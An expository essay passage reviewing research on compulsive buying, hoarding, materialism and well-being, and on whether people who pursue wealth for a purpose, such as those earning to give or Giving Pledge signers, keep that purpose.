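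### Addiction, impulse or mood?

Psychiatrists in the 1990s considered grouping compulsive buying with OCD. This idea has lost support, partly because controlled trials did not show that fluvoxamine, a drug used for OCD, helped compulsive buyers. They also tend to describe their shopping as chaotic and unplanned, whereas people with OCD often follow rituals.

Those who regard compulsive buying as an impulse-control problem emphasise the tension that builds before people buy and the relief that buying brings, while those who regard it as an addiction emphasise craving and how shopping cues trigger it. Among the experts in the Delphi study who thought it was a distinct disorder and said how to classify it, about three-quarters chose addiction. Decades earlier, the consumer researchers Thomas O'Guinn and Ronald Faber had centred their definition on mood. *Pathological buying on the rise* (2024)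 quotes them as describing repetitive buying "that occurs as a response to negative events or feelings".

Recent research supports parts of each view. *Empirical support for recognizing pathological buying/shopping as a mental disorder* (Müller, 2026) compared 62 people with pathological buying, 62 whose buying was risky and 117 ordinary buyers. The pathological buyers craved shopping more than ordinary buyers did, and did worse on a task that required them to respond to some shopping-related pictures and hold back from others. But they did no worse on several general tests of thinking and decision-making. This suggests that their self-control problem is fairly specific to shopping, which fits an addiction better than a general lack of restraint. However, they gave up more than the other groups to get a reward sooner.

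According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, Ni and colleagues published interviews in June 2026 with 51 people who had experience of compulsive buying. Most described losing control and shopping to change their mood. Fewer described tolerance (needing to buy more to get the same effect) or withdrawal symptoms. Ni and colleagues still favour calling it an addiction, arguing that not every addiction involves tolerance and withdrawal. But the psychologist Mark Griffiths says in Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction* that a behaviour must meet all six of his criteria to count as an addiction, and that very few people's shopping would.

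The dispute is partly about words, since someone can crave a purchase, fail to resist it and make it because she is miserable. But the views predict different things if her mood improves. If she shops only to feel better, successful treatment for depression should greatly reduce her shopping. If cues can trigger the urge by themselves, she should still feel it when she sees an advert on a good day. Thomas (2024) reviewed 16 studies and found that people under more stress tend to have worse symptoms, but this correlation doesn't show which view is right, because debts from shopping could also cause the stress.

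The treatment research can't settle it either. Müller, Trotzke and colleagues (2025), in *Psychotherapy research for compulsive buying-shopping disorder*, report that group cognitive behavioural therapy reduces symptoms more than a waiting list does. But nobody had published a new controlled trial for over a decade, and the old ones were small and didn't investigate how the therapy worked. In an unpublished follow-up of 26 patients three to five years after group therapy, six had symptoms of the disorder. Müller and Trotzke's group propose teaching people to look at their favourite shopping app until the urge to browse fades. If this reduced people's buying even when they were unhappy, it would be good evidence that cues matter.

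None of the treatment trials took online shopping into account, although *Effects of acute stress on cue reactivity and implicit cognitions* (2025) reports that compulsive buyers have largely moved from shops to websites, or use both. A person who shops on her phone is never far from the cues and can buy at any hour. According to *Online Shopping Addiction in Association with Depression, Anxiety, and Stress* (August 2026), online shopping addiction is commonly treated as the online form of compulsive buying, and its status as a separate internet-use disorder remains in dispute. In the Delphi study, neither clinicians nor researchers reached agreement on recording whether a patient shops mainly online.

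### How the miser differs

The miser resembles people with these conditions in having more than he uses, but in other ways he is quite unlike them.

| | Hoarding disorder | Compulsive buying | Miser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person finds hard | Parting with things | Not buying | Spending |
| What happens to what was acquired | It piles up and gets in the way | It often lies unused or leaves the house | It stays ready to use |
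| Typical reason | Possible use, memories or looks | Excitement or relief | Love of having money, or fear of needing it |
| View of the behaviour | Usually sees it as part of who they are | Often regrets it | Either |

The bottom row draws partly on *Overlapping Spectrum of Impulsivity and Compulsivity Across Psychiatric Disorders* (2025), which reports that most people with hoarding disorder see their symptoms as consistent with their self-image. On the reflection test, they would often endorse keeping things, while compulsive buyers would often reject their buying.

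The compulsive buyer is nearly the miser's opposite. She gives up money, which she could use for almost anything, to get a coat she will not wear. Hoarders are more like misers because both refuse to let go of what they have, but the miser gives up more by keeping it. The woman with the cardboard tubes would have had much the same life if she had used every one of them, while the retired shopkeeper could have used the money to go to Lisbon.

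The shopkeeper's savings also take up no space. He could refuse every holiday and have £450,000 in the bank, but if his house was tidy he wouldn't meet the criteria for hoarding disorder. Clinics are therefore a poor place to look for misers. But people who hoard, like many cautious savers, keep things for a need that has no date. A saver who worries about nursing-home fees has a much better reason than someone waiting for an art teacher, but neither can ever be sure that the need won't arise.

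### Are these extremes of something ordinary?

Whether we can learn about other people from such patients depends partly on whether their traits vary smoothly across the population, as height does, or occur only in a separate group.

Researchers can test this with *taxometric analysis*. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (2025), which found a continuum for gaming problems among German adolescents, explains the procedure. The researchers simulate one population that contains two distinct groups and another that varies smoothly, keeping other features of the real data the same. They measure how far the pattern in the real data is from each simulation, and calculate

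$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{distance from continuum}}{\text{distance from continuum} + \text{distance from two groups}}$$

If the distances were 0.02 and 0.06, the index would be 0.25, which is well below 0.5 and so favours a continuum. An index well above 0.5 would favour two groups. Timpano, Broman-Fulks and colleagues (2013), in *A Taxometric Exploration of the Latent Structure of Hoarding*, applied taxometric methods to three large samples. Taxometric studies have generally favoured a continuum for hoarding, as they have for washing and checking.

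Other evidence supports this. *A systematic review and realist synthesis on toilet paper hoarding* reports that hoarding symptoms involve the same brain areas in patients and in healthy people. *Psychological mechanism of acceptance and commitment therapy and rational emotive behavior therapy* cites research on college students in China, where people may regard hoarding as thrift. About 52 per cent of the students reported some hoarding behaviour, but only about 4 per cent met the criteria for the disorder.

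The evidence on compulsive buying is less clear. Müller concluded from the 2026 comparison that pathological buying is a distinct syndrome, because pathological buyers had more distress, anxiety and depression than even risky buyers. But interviewers had sorted people into the three groups by how serious their buying problems were, so some of these differences were bound to appear even if the groups differed only in degree. On materialism, impulsiveness and craving, pathological buyers differed only from ordinary buyers, which looks more like a gradual increase than a sharp break.

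Even on a smooth continuum, people may behave as they do for different reasons. Most very tall people have tall parents, but a few have a tumour that makes them produce too much growth hormone, and studying those few would be a bad way to learn why some families are tall. Compulsive buyers often have depression, anxiety or another disorder, which may cause much of their buying. Müller, Brand and colleagues also distinguish compulsive buying from occasional overbuying only for wealth, possessions or status, so clinicians try to exclude the most ordinary acquisitive motives.

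The continuum is based on hoarding scales, which measure clutter and difficulty discarding things, so a high score need not reflect an extreme desire to be rich. If hoarding and the desire for wealth were the same trait, retirees who can't bring themselves to spend their savings should also tend to have cluttered homes. They may well do, but a banker who gives away last year's suits and works until midnight to double his fortune is acquisitive without resembling someone who hoards.

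The case for generalising from compulsive buyers is weaker still. Many people buy a new coat to cheer themselves up after a bad week and then wear it for ten years. *Emotion-linked shopping in digital media environments* (October 2026) concludes that existing studies of adolescents and young adults do not establish that ordinary emotional shopping progresses to the disorder.

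## Are people who prize money and possessions worse off?

Most people who care a great deal about money have no psychiatric disorder. Psychologists call it *materialism* when people give high priority to money, possessions, image and status relative to other aims. Materialistic people tend to be less happy than others, but the difference is small, and it is unclear how much of it materialism causes. The finding is also limited evidence about people who want money for its own sake, because the questionnaires mostly don't measure that desire.

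### Two questionnaires

Marsha Richins and Scott Dawson published the Material Values Scale in 1992. It asks people how much they agree with three kinds of statements. Some are about how central possessions are to their lives, such as "I like a lot of luxury in my life". Others are about possessions as a sign of success, such as "I admire people who own expensive homes, cars, and clothes". The rest are about possessions as a source of happiness, for example that they would be happier if they could afford to buy more.

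In Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan's 1993 Aspiration Index, people rate how important various goals are to them. The current version covers seven goals. Wealth, fame and image are *extrinsic* goals, which depend on outside rewards or approval. Personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and health are *intrinsic* goals, which Kasser and Ryan consider satisfying in themselves. For example, people rate how important it is "to have many expensive possessions" and "to have deep enduring relationships". Researchers can use the raw ratings or compare each person's ratings of the extrinsic goals with their ratings of the rest.

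The Aspiration Index classifies goals as intrinsic or extrinsic by their content, whereas in philosophy "intrinsic" usually describes what is valued for its own sake. Money is therefore an extrinsic goal on the index even for Mill's miser, who wants it for its own sake, and friendship is an intrinsic goal even for a salesman who makes friends only to find customers.

Neither questionnaire would be very good at identifying misers. The retired shopkeeper dislikes luxury, doesn't admire other people's cars and doesn't want to be famous. He would probably score lower than a woman who spends her whole salary on clothes and saves nothing.

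### How strong is the link?

*The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (Dittmar, Bond and colleagues, 2014) combined 753 correlations from 259 samples. Almost a third of the samples came from unpublished research, which reduces the risk that disappointing results are missing. A negative correlation means more materialistic people were worse off. The table gives the estimates for overall measures of how happy and satisfied people are.

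| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with well-being | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of money, rated by itself | −0.08 | 0.6% |
| How much the person values having money | −0.11 | 1.2% |
| Importance of money compared with other goals | −0.16 | 2.6% |
| Importance of wealth, fame and image compared with other goals | −0.16 | 2.6% |
| Material values, as in Richins and Dawson's scale | −0.19 | 3.6% |

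The last column, the square of the correlation, gives the share of the differences in well-being that one could predict from people's materialism. Even for the broadest measure, more than 96 per cent of the differences have to do with other things. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.19 means that about 56 per cent of people who are more materialistic than average are less happy than average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link. For the importance of money by itself, the figure is 53 per cent.

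Random errors in people's answers make correlations look weaker than they are. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The typical reliabilities were 0.81 for materialism and 0.85 for well-being, so the correction gives roughly

$$\frac{-0.19}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.85}} \approx -0.23$$

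Dittmar and colleagues, who corrected the samples individually, arrived at −0.24. That is still less than 6 per cent of the variance.

Part of the correlation found with the Material Values Scale may be built into its questions. People taking it are asked whether being able to buy more would make them happier, and someone who is already content has less reason to agree. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Aspiration Index has no questions about happiness and its correlation is only slightly smaller.

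The correlation also varies a lot around the average. Dittmar and colleagues estimated that the corrected correlation would range from −0.45 to 0.10 across the middle 80 per cent of populations. In surveys from southern Europe, people who thought it important to be rich were somewhat more satisfied with their lives than others. Dittmar and colleagues also dropped two samples with large positive correlations, one Thai and one Czech, as outliers before most of their analyses. Their conclusion that they had found no evidence of positive associations is true of their averages, but not of every group of people.

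The link was weaker among people who worked in or studied fields like business (−0.12) than in samples with nobody from such fields (−0.19). It did not depend on income. But of the samples that reported personal income, half had a typical income of about $30,000 or less, and hardly any studies of materialism have included multimillionaires. We can therefore learn very little from this research about the people whose saving Carroll found so hard to explain.

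### Wanting money or putting it first

The difference between −0.08 for the importance of money and −0.16 for its importance compared with other goals suggests that how people rank money among their goals matters more than how much they want it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) examined this using 105 studies of the Aspiration Index, with about 70,000 participants. People who gave wealth, fame and image higher raw ratings were very slightly happier (a correlation of 0.07), but people who rated them higher relative to their other goals were less happy (−0.21).

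Their example shows how the relative score works. A person rates wealth 5, fame 6 and image 7, but growth 4, relationships 3, community 4 and health 3. Her ratings average 6 for the three extrinsic goals and 4.57 for all seven, so her relative score is 1.43. If she later rated each of the other four goals 6, her relative score would fall to zero. By this measure she would have become much less materialistic, even though she wanted wealth as much as before.

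If *E* is her average for the three extrinsic goals and *I* is her average for the four intrinsic ones, the relative score is

$$E - \frac{3E + 4I}{7} = \frac{4}{7}(E - I)$$

So it just measures the gap between the two. This makes the correlation of −0.21 difficult to interpret, because intrinsic goals go with greater well-being. Their raw ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with it. Suppose that people's extrinsic and intrinsic ratings vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The gap would then have a correlation with well-being of

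$$\frac{0.07 - 0.26}{\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.5}} = -0.19$$

This is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues found, and it doesn't require wanting money to be harmful in itself. Much of the apparent harm of putting wealth first could come from caring too little about friends, health and other people.

The same calculation fits the results for distress less well. Intrinsic goals had a correlation of −0.11 with measures such as depression and anxiety. If extrinsic goals had no link with distress, the gap should correlate with it at about 0.11, but the actual correlation was 0.23. Caring about wealth, fame and image is therefore probably linked to some distress, whatever else a person cares about.

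Bradshaw, Ryan and colleagues defend *goal-contents theory*, which holds that people need to feel that they act freely, are capable and are close to others, and that intrinsic goals meet these needs more directly than extrinsic ones. They reply to contrary findings that, under the theory, wanting money was never bad, only putting it first. They also argue that raw ratings partly measure how much someone strives for anything, and that people with goals are happier than people without them.

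This is a good answer to a Polish study that found higher well-being among people with high raw ratings for extrinsic goals, but not to two Romanian studies that used relative scores. One found no harm from putting extrinsic goals first, and in the other, people who put wealth first were more satisfied with their lives. Bradshaw and colleagues expected such exceptions to disappear when they combined all the results, and on average they did. They call the harm universal, but the evidence for that is thin, because only 14 of the studies related relative scores for extrinsic goals to well-being, and all of these scores came from Asia, Eastern Europe and North America.

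*Associations between two conceptualizations of materialism and subjective wellbeing in China* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2022) combined 56 Chinese studies with 52,368 participants. Materialistic values had a correlation of −0.205 with well-being, about the same as elsewhere. The correlation for extrinsic goals was −0.048, which was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues note that most Chinese studies used raw ratings, which show little or no harm in other countries either, so the weaker correlation may not mean that extrinsic goals do less harm in China.

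### Which comes first?

Defenders of goal-contents theory think that chasing wealth crowds out friendships and other satisfying things. Some evidence fits this view. In 23 sets of results that Dittmar and colleagues examined, the correlation between materialism and well-being shrank from −0.10 to −0.03 once they controlled for how close people felt to others. But the correlation would also shrink if lonely people were unhappy and turned to possessions for comfort.

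The evidence is surprisingly weak for a rival explanation, that materialists are never satisfied with what they have because they could always have more and somebody is always richer. This explanation resembles Allport's idea that unfinished pursuits keep people discontented. Across 22 sets of results, materialistic people were more satisfied with their finances than other people about as often as they were less satisfied.

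*Breaking the Loop* (Moldes, Zaleskiewicz and Gąsiorowska, 2024) combined 72 studies with 44,376 participants and found that more materialistic people tended to have lower social well-being, which includes feeling accepted, being satisfied with one's relationships and not being lonely. The correlation was −0.18, equivalent to about 3 per cent of the variance in social well-being. It was stronger in children and adolescents (about −0.20) than in adults (−0.16).

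Moldes and colleagues concluded that materialism and poor relationships cause each other, but most of their evidence can't show this. In the non-experimental studies, they found that results didn't differ according to which direction of cause the original researchers had proposed. This was to be expected, because a correlation is the same whichever variable is treated as the cause. Only 17 results came from experiments, with a total of 1,251 participants. Nine tested whether encouraging materialism affected people's social well-being, and eight tested the reverse. Both effects were moderate, at −0.31 and −0.25, but there were too few results to tell which is larger.

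Studies that follow people over time are more informative. *Changes in Materialism, Changes in Well-Being* (2014), by Kasser and several colleagues, reports three, lasting six months, two years and twelve years. In all three, people tended to become less happy as they came to care relatively more about money and possessions, and happier as they came to care less. This rules out the explanation that materialists are merely people with a permanently gloomy temperament. It does not show which change came first, though, and an event such as a divorce could cause both.

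The same paper describes an experiment in which a programme encouraged American adolescents to share and save money as well as spend it. The programme reduced materialism among those who had been highly materialistic, and their self-esteem rose over the following months compared with a control group. This is the most direct evidence that becoming less materialistic is good for people. But the programme may have raised their self-esteem in some other way, such as by making them feel more competent with money, and the experiment provides no evidence about adults who have pursued wealth for decades.

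Most other experiments have been much briefer. Moldes and Ku (2020), in *Materialistic cues make us miserable*, combined the results of 27 of them, with 3,649 participants. Researchers typically showed some people advertisements for luxury goods, or had them unscramble sentences containing words like "expensive", then asked everyone how they felt. The materialistic cues lowered individual well-being by 0.39 standard deviations on average. This means that about 61 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen the cues would score lower than one who had not.

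There are several reasons to doubt this figure. The average experiment had only 135 participants, and Moldes and Ku judged that 37 per cent of the studies were too small to detect a typical effect reliably. They recommended at least 82 people in each group. The results also varied less than chance would normally produce, which is odd for such a mixed collection, although this may be because several results often came from the same people. Some comparisons were also unfair. In one experiment, 50 students looked at pictures of either luxury goods or natural scenery, so any difference in mood may have arisen because the scenery cheered up one group rather than because the luxury goods depressed the other.

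Moldes and Ku left out experiments that reminded people only of money, so the failed attempts to repeat money priming do not count directly against their result. But the methods are similar enough to justify caution. Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with lasting values. Moldes and Ku point out that a few minutes in a laboratory are too short for anyone to neglect friends in pursuit of wealth. They think luxury advertisements make people feel worse by prompting them to compare themselves with an ideal they can't match, which could happen even to someone who doesn't care much about money.

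There is also evidence that insecurity makes people materialistic. Dittmar and colleagues cite research in which people who had cold, controlling mothers, divorced parents or a poor upbringing tended to care more about money and possessions. In experiments, people also became more materialistic after researchers made them doubt themselves or think about death or economic hardship. Like the other experiments, these are weakened by their reliance on brief reminders. Rik Pieters published a better study in 2013, which followed more than 2,500 Dutch consumers over six years. He found that loneliness led to later materialism more than materialism led to later loneliness.

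So the link probably exists partly because unhappiness makes people more materialistic, and materialism may then make them unhappier. If materialism starts with insecurity, a materialistic person resembles the cautious saver more than the miser, because she wants possessions for the comfort or acceptance she hopes they will bring.

### What do materialists want money for?

Someone who agrees that she would be happier if she could afford to buy more is describing money as a means. She may be mistaken. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a study by Christopher Niemiec and others in which college students who had achieved their extrinsic goals two years later were no happier for it, while those who had achieved intrinsic goals were. Other studies have found small or moderate benefits from achieving extrinsic goals, so the belief is not always wrong. But being mistaken about what brings happiness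 does not make money an end for her. She hasn't lost happiness as an end either, because she is still pursuing it, though badly.

Suppose she takes a second job to buy a bigger house, expecting to be happier there, but sees so little of her friends that she ends up lonely. She took the job to be happier and might resign if she realised that it wasn't making her so, which means she did not choose money over happiness. Her situation can still look like a failure of the sacrifice test, because she has given up the original end to get more of the means.

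In *The Meaning of Things* (1981), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and the sociologist Eugene Rochberg-Halton distinguished two kinds of materialism. In *instrumental* materialism, possessions help people pursue their other goals. In *terminal* materialism, which they considered the dangerous kind, consumption has become an end in itself. A carpenter who loves good tools because of what he can make with them would be an instrumental materialist, but he would be a terminal one if he kept buying tools for the sake of buying them.

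If they were right, instrumental materialism should do little or no harm, but the data are mixed. Joseph Sirgy devised a nine-item measure of instrumental materialism, and Dittmar and colleagues list samples from six countries in which he compared it with life satisfaction. The correlations ranged from 0.41 in Germany to −0.23 in the United States, though the American correlation was only −0.03 when satisfaction was measured with a single question. Wanting things as a means evidently does not guarantee contentment. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of materialism in the same people to find out whether wanting things as an end is worse.

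What people want money for may matter more than whether they want it as a means. Abhishek Srivastava, Edwin Locke and Kathryn Bartol tested this in *Money and Subjective Well-Being* (2001). They identified ten motives for making money and sorted them into three groups. One group included security, supporting a family and pride in achievements. Another covered freedom to act, including leisure and giving to charity. The third consisted of doing better than other people and overcoming self-doubt.

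They then studied 266 business students and 145 entrepreneurs. In both samples, people who considered money more important than other goals had somewhat lower well-being, with correlations of −0.11 and −0.21. But when the researchers took the third group of motives into account, the importance of money was no longer significantly related to well-being. On this evidence, wanting £100,000 to secure your family's future is no particular reason to expect unhappiness, though wanting it to outdo your brother may be.

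All ten motives treat money as a means to something else, so the unhappiness in these samples was apparently not due to money having become an end. It came with two particular motives, outdoing other people and overcoming self-doubt, and money doesn't serve either very well. Someone who outdoes his brother can still find someone richer to envy, as Keynes pointed out about the desire for superiority, and a large salary may do nothing for self-doubt. Self-doubt may also have made people unhappy before they ever thought about money, in which case wanting money is just a symptom of the self-doubt.

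Defenders of goal-contents theory have two replies. In 2004, Kennon Sheldon, Ryan, Edward Deci and Kasser reported that people's goals and their reasons for pursuing them each predicted well-being when the researchers considered both together, so the reasons did not fully account for the link between goals and well-being. Work by Dittmar and colleagues suggests the second reply. They found that measures of money alone had the weakest links with well-being, and they argue that materialism is a cluster of values that includes status and image. If so, Srivastava and his colleagues removed part of materialism itself when they controlled for the wish to outdo others, and did not explain its effect away.

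The second reply persuasively defends the research on materialism, but it makes that research less relevant to the love of money. If the harm comes from the whole cluster, we can't infer that a person who loves money without caring about status or image will be unhappy. The questionnaires' closest measure of this trait is the importance of money by itself, which shares less than 1 per cent of its variance with well-being. Even this measure includes people who consider money important because they can't pay the rent.

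Pieters's study of Dutch consumers came closer to separating means from ends because he distinguished between reasons for valuing possessions. People who valued them as a cure for unhappiness or a measure of success tended to become lonelier over time, while people who simply enjoyed having and using nice things tended to become less lonely. Enjoying a thing is not quite the same as wanting it for its own sake, but it is much closer to that than wanting it in order to be happy or successful. The result fits Mill's tolerant view of acquired pleasures better than the common assumption that people become worse off when they start to love possessions for their own sake.

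One way to tell whether a desire is final or rests on a mistaken belief would be to correct the belief. If a woman wants a bigger house because she thinks it will make her happy, good evidence that it won't should make her want it less. Kasser's adolescents became less materialistic after a fairly modest programme, which would be easier to explain if their materialism rested partly on beliefs about what money could do for them. Mill's miser, by contrast, might accept everything the programme taught about money and happiness and still not want to spend any.

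## Do people who seek wealth for a purpose keep the purpose?

Questionnaires on materialism don't record what people first wanted money for. A woman who takes a job at a bank so that she can one day fund a clinic has stated her purpose in advance, so her case is a better test of whether people keep the purpose they started with. If the clinic never opens, she may have stopped caring about it, she may still plan to open it later, or she may have liked banking all along and never cared much about the clinic. Nobody seems to have followed a large group of such people throughout their careers, but researchers have studied shorter periods.

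### Law students

Some students go to law school to help people and leave to work for large companies. In *Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?* (2004), the psychologist Kennon Sheldon and the law professor Lawrence Krieger measured students' values and well-being during law school. The students began happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but their well-being had dropped sharply by the end of the first year. By then, they were also less motivated to study by interest in the work. Students whose well-being fell tended to have come to care more about their appearance and less about serving the community.

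Students who enjoyed the work most got the best grades. Good grades predicted a shift in career plans towards lucrative, stressful jobs and away from public service.

These changes happened within the same people, so the type of person who chooses law can't fully explain them. They are also the closest this research comes to showing a changed end. But the value that rose was appearance, which nobody pursues as a means to serving the community, so a means didn't replace its end here. The change in career plans is closer to that kind of replacement, though students with good grades also get better offers. A graduate who takes a corporate job for five years to pay off her loans and then leaves for public service has only delayed her plan.

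Sheldon and Krieger (2007), in *Understanding the Negative Effects of Legal Education on Law Students*, followed students at two law schools for three years. Well-being fell at both, but it fell less among students who felt their teachers respected their choices and opinions. This suggests that much of the harm comes from how schools treat students rather than from the prospect of a large salary.

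### Graduates who got what they wanted

In *The path taken*, Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009) gave 147 American graduates the Aspiration Index one year and two years after college, and asked how far they had attained each goal. Graduates who cared more about wealth, fame and image in the first survey had got further with these goals by the second. In the researchers' statistical model, attaining these goals was unrelated to well-being, as Bradshaw and colleagues noted, but was associated with more anxiety, bad moods and physical symptoms (0.38).

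The link with distress is less alarming than it looks, because the model also adjusts for how far people had attained goals like friendship and health. Without that adjustment, the correlations between attaining wealth, fame or image and the three kinds of distress run from −0.12 to 0.13, and none is statistically significant. Graduates who felt they had attained fame or image were a little happier than others. Hardly any of the graduates had become rich, since the average rating for attaining wealth was 2.3 out of 7.

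The same data allow a small test of whether pursuing money crowds out other purposes. A year later, graduates who had most wanted to be wealthy reported about as much progress in their relationships, personal growth, health and community involvement as other graduates did (correlations between −0.05 and 0.10). There was no sign of crowding out, though a year is too short to rule out a slow change.

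Niemiec and colleagues also asked in the second survey how important each goal was, but did not use those answers in this analysis. The answers could have shown whether people who make progress towards wealth come to want it more and care less about other things. The analysis is about whether attaining goals makes people happy, so it can't show whether people who sought wealth for a purpose kept that purpose.

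### Does wanting success weaken concern for others?

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power and achievement, which he called self-enhancing values, lie opposite concern for other people. If strengthening one side weakens the other, years of striving to get ahead would make the banker who wants to fund a clinic care less about its patients.

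Gregory Maio and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2009. In one, after they changed how important people considered some values, people gave less importance to the values on the opposite side of the circle. In another, they subtly reminded some people of achievement and others of kindness. People reminded of achievement did better on a puzzle but were less willing to help the experimenter, and the kindness reminder had the opposite effects.

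These experiments lasted minutes, and the second used the same kind of brief reminder as the money-priming research that other laboratories could not repeat. More importantly, none of the participants was pursuing achievement to help others. A surgeon who wants to be the best in her hospital so that fewer patients die may think of her patients more often as she improves.

Among the graduates Niemiec studied, wanting wealth was almost uncorrelated with valuing close relationships (−0.02) or helping the community (−0.06). Some people rate everything as important, which could hide a conflict between these goals. But if wanting wealth strongly displaced concern for others, the correlations should be more clearly negative.

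### When the money arrives by luck

Lottery winners are chosen by chance, so researchers can use lotteries to study what people do when they suddenly need to earn less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, uses tax and employment records for about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. It compares people who had the same chance of winning a given amount. In one lottery, winners drew a ticket from a stack on a morning television show to find out how much they had won. Other players had a savings account that awarded prizes instead of interest. About half of all Swedes held such an account in the late 1980s, so the players were not an unusual group.

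Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) reduced earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 per cent of the average. Most of the reduction came from working fewer hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer, industry or occupation.

People ease off when they have more, but only slightly. Cesarini and colleagues estimated that someone who wins the lottery at 20 will earn about 17 kronor less over a lifetime for every 100 kronor won, and someone who wins at 60 about 4 kronor less. A million kronor was worth only about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, so the fact that winners kept earning isn't evidence that earning had become an end in itself.

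More interestingly, winners did not change occupation. If many people were doing jobs they disliked until they could afford to do something better, a large prize should have led some of them to switch. Perhaps the prizes were too small, or perhaps most people had no such plan. Nobody asked the players what they had been earning money for, so we can't tell from the records whether they had lost sight of that purpose.

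For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won them, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The mental-health questions covered things like anxiety, sleep and concentration, according to a summary from the Swedish Institute for Social Research.

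This is better evidence than Niemiec's that money can do people lasting good, because chance decided who won. Satisfaction with their finances seems to be an important part of the effect. A winner who is still pleased with her finances fifteen years later could be enjoying what the money buys, the security it gives or just the balance, and the survey does not distinguish between these.

### Earning to give

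The people most like the banker belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In the early 2010s, some of its members began *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. They stated their purpose before they had the money, so they should be ideal subjects for research on whether people who seek wealth for a purpose keep that purpose.

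The evidence about them is poor. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who founded charities within the movement, published an informal count of a few dozen people he knew who had once been committed to giving. He judged that about half had drifted away within roughly five years. His acquaintances were not a random sample, and he had to guess at some people's commitment. Surveys of the movement's members probably undercount those who drift away, because people who have lost interest are unlikely to respond.

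Lapsing can also mean very different things. Suppose a trader stops donating 40 per cent of his salary. If he has left to run a malaria charity on a quarter of the pay, he has kept the purpose and changed the means. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers adviser, encouraged such moves when it concluded that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. If he has bought a house and plans to start donating again once the mortgage is paid off, he has postponed his giving. He has lost the purpose only if he no longer cares about malaria and works for the bonus.

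Even then, banking may not be what changed him. Many people's ideals weaken between the ages of 22 and 35, whatever they do for a living. A useful study would compare traders with people who joined the movement at the same time, were equally committed and went to work for charities. If the traders lapsed more often, the pursuit of money would be a plausible cause, although the people who chose trading might have been more interested in money from the start.

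The movement's most notorious example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave away much of his salary as a trader and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he lost his original purpose or kept it but let it excuse almost anything, and his case is little evidence about others who earned to give.

### The Giving Pledge

Much more is known about billionaires. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity, during life or by will. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed it.

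Most signers probably did not get rich in order to give. The political scientist Hans Peter Schmitz found that the letters in which they explain their decision mainly express gratitude and obligation. Some signers also said they had no better use for the extra money. Their charitable purpose seems to have come after the wealth, so a signer who never gives hasn't necessarily lost sight of what he first wanted money for. The pledge instead tests whether people carry out a purpose they have announced.

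*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) tracks the 57 Americans who signed the pledge in 2010. It was published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. Of the 57, 14 had died, 11 were no longer billionaires and 32 still were. Those 32 were worth 283 per cent more than when they signed, or 166 per cent more after inflation. The report gives the growth rate as almost 19 per cent a year, but this is just 283 per cent divided by fifteen years. The compound rate is about 9.4 per cent, which is still fast for people who have pledged to give their money away.

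To measure how much each signer had given, the researchers calculated

$$\text{share given} = \frac{\text{gifts so far}}{\text{gifts so far} + \text{current wealth}}$$

The 32 had given an average of 17.8 per cent. The table, in billions of dollars, applies the formula to the report's estimates for some well-known signers.

| Signer | Given | Still has | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura and John Arnold | 4.76 | 2.93 | 62% |
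| MacKenzie Scott (signed 2019) | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| George Lucas and Mellody Hobson | 3.6 | 4.7 | 43% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | 58 | 136 | 30% |
| Warren Buffett | 55 | 162 | 25% |
| Larry Ellison | 1 | 162 | 0.6% |

The Arnolds were the only living signers from 2010 who had given away more than half of their wealth by this formula. But the formula understates the share given by people who gave early. Suppose a man with $10 billion gives away $4 billion, and the remaining $6 billion then quadruples. He gave 40 per cent of what he had, but the formula puts his share at 14 per cent because it counts growth in the money he kept but not in the money he gave.

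None of the living signers has broken the promise, either, since it sets no schedule and they can still leave half their wealth in their wills. The figures show that they are delaying. Signers who have died are a better test because they can't put it off any longer. Collins and colleagues found that only 8 of the 22 deceased American signers gave at least half, counting bequests, though the average share given was 43 per cent.

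These figures are rough. The report puts 13 others below half, which leaves one person unaccounted for, and some estates were still unsettled. It also values the fortunes of the 14 dead signers from 2010 at $59 billion, but elsewhere values those of all 22 dead signers at $43.4 billion. Still, unless the errors are large, many people who promised half their wealth died without giving it. They may have cared more about keeping the money or leaving it to their families, or they may have expected to live longer.

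### Is waiting a good excuse?

A billionaire can argue that waiting helps charity, because $1 billion growing at 9.4 per cent a year becomes about $3.8 billion in fifteen years and will then pay for more clinics. But the argument for waiting will be just as good in fifteen years, as it always was for Carroll's tailor. It also leaves out the patients who need a clinic now.

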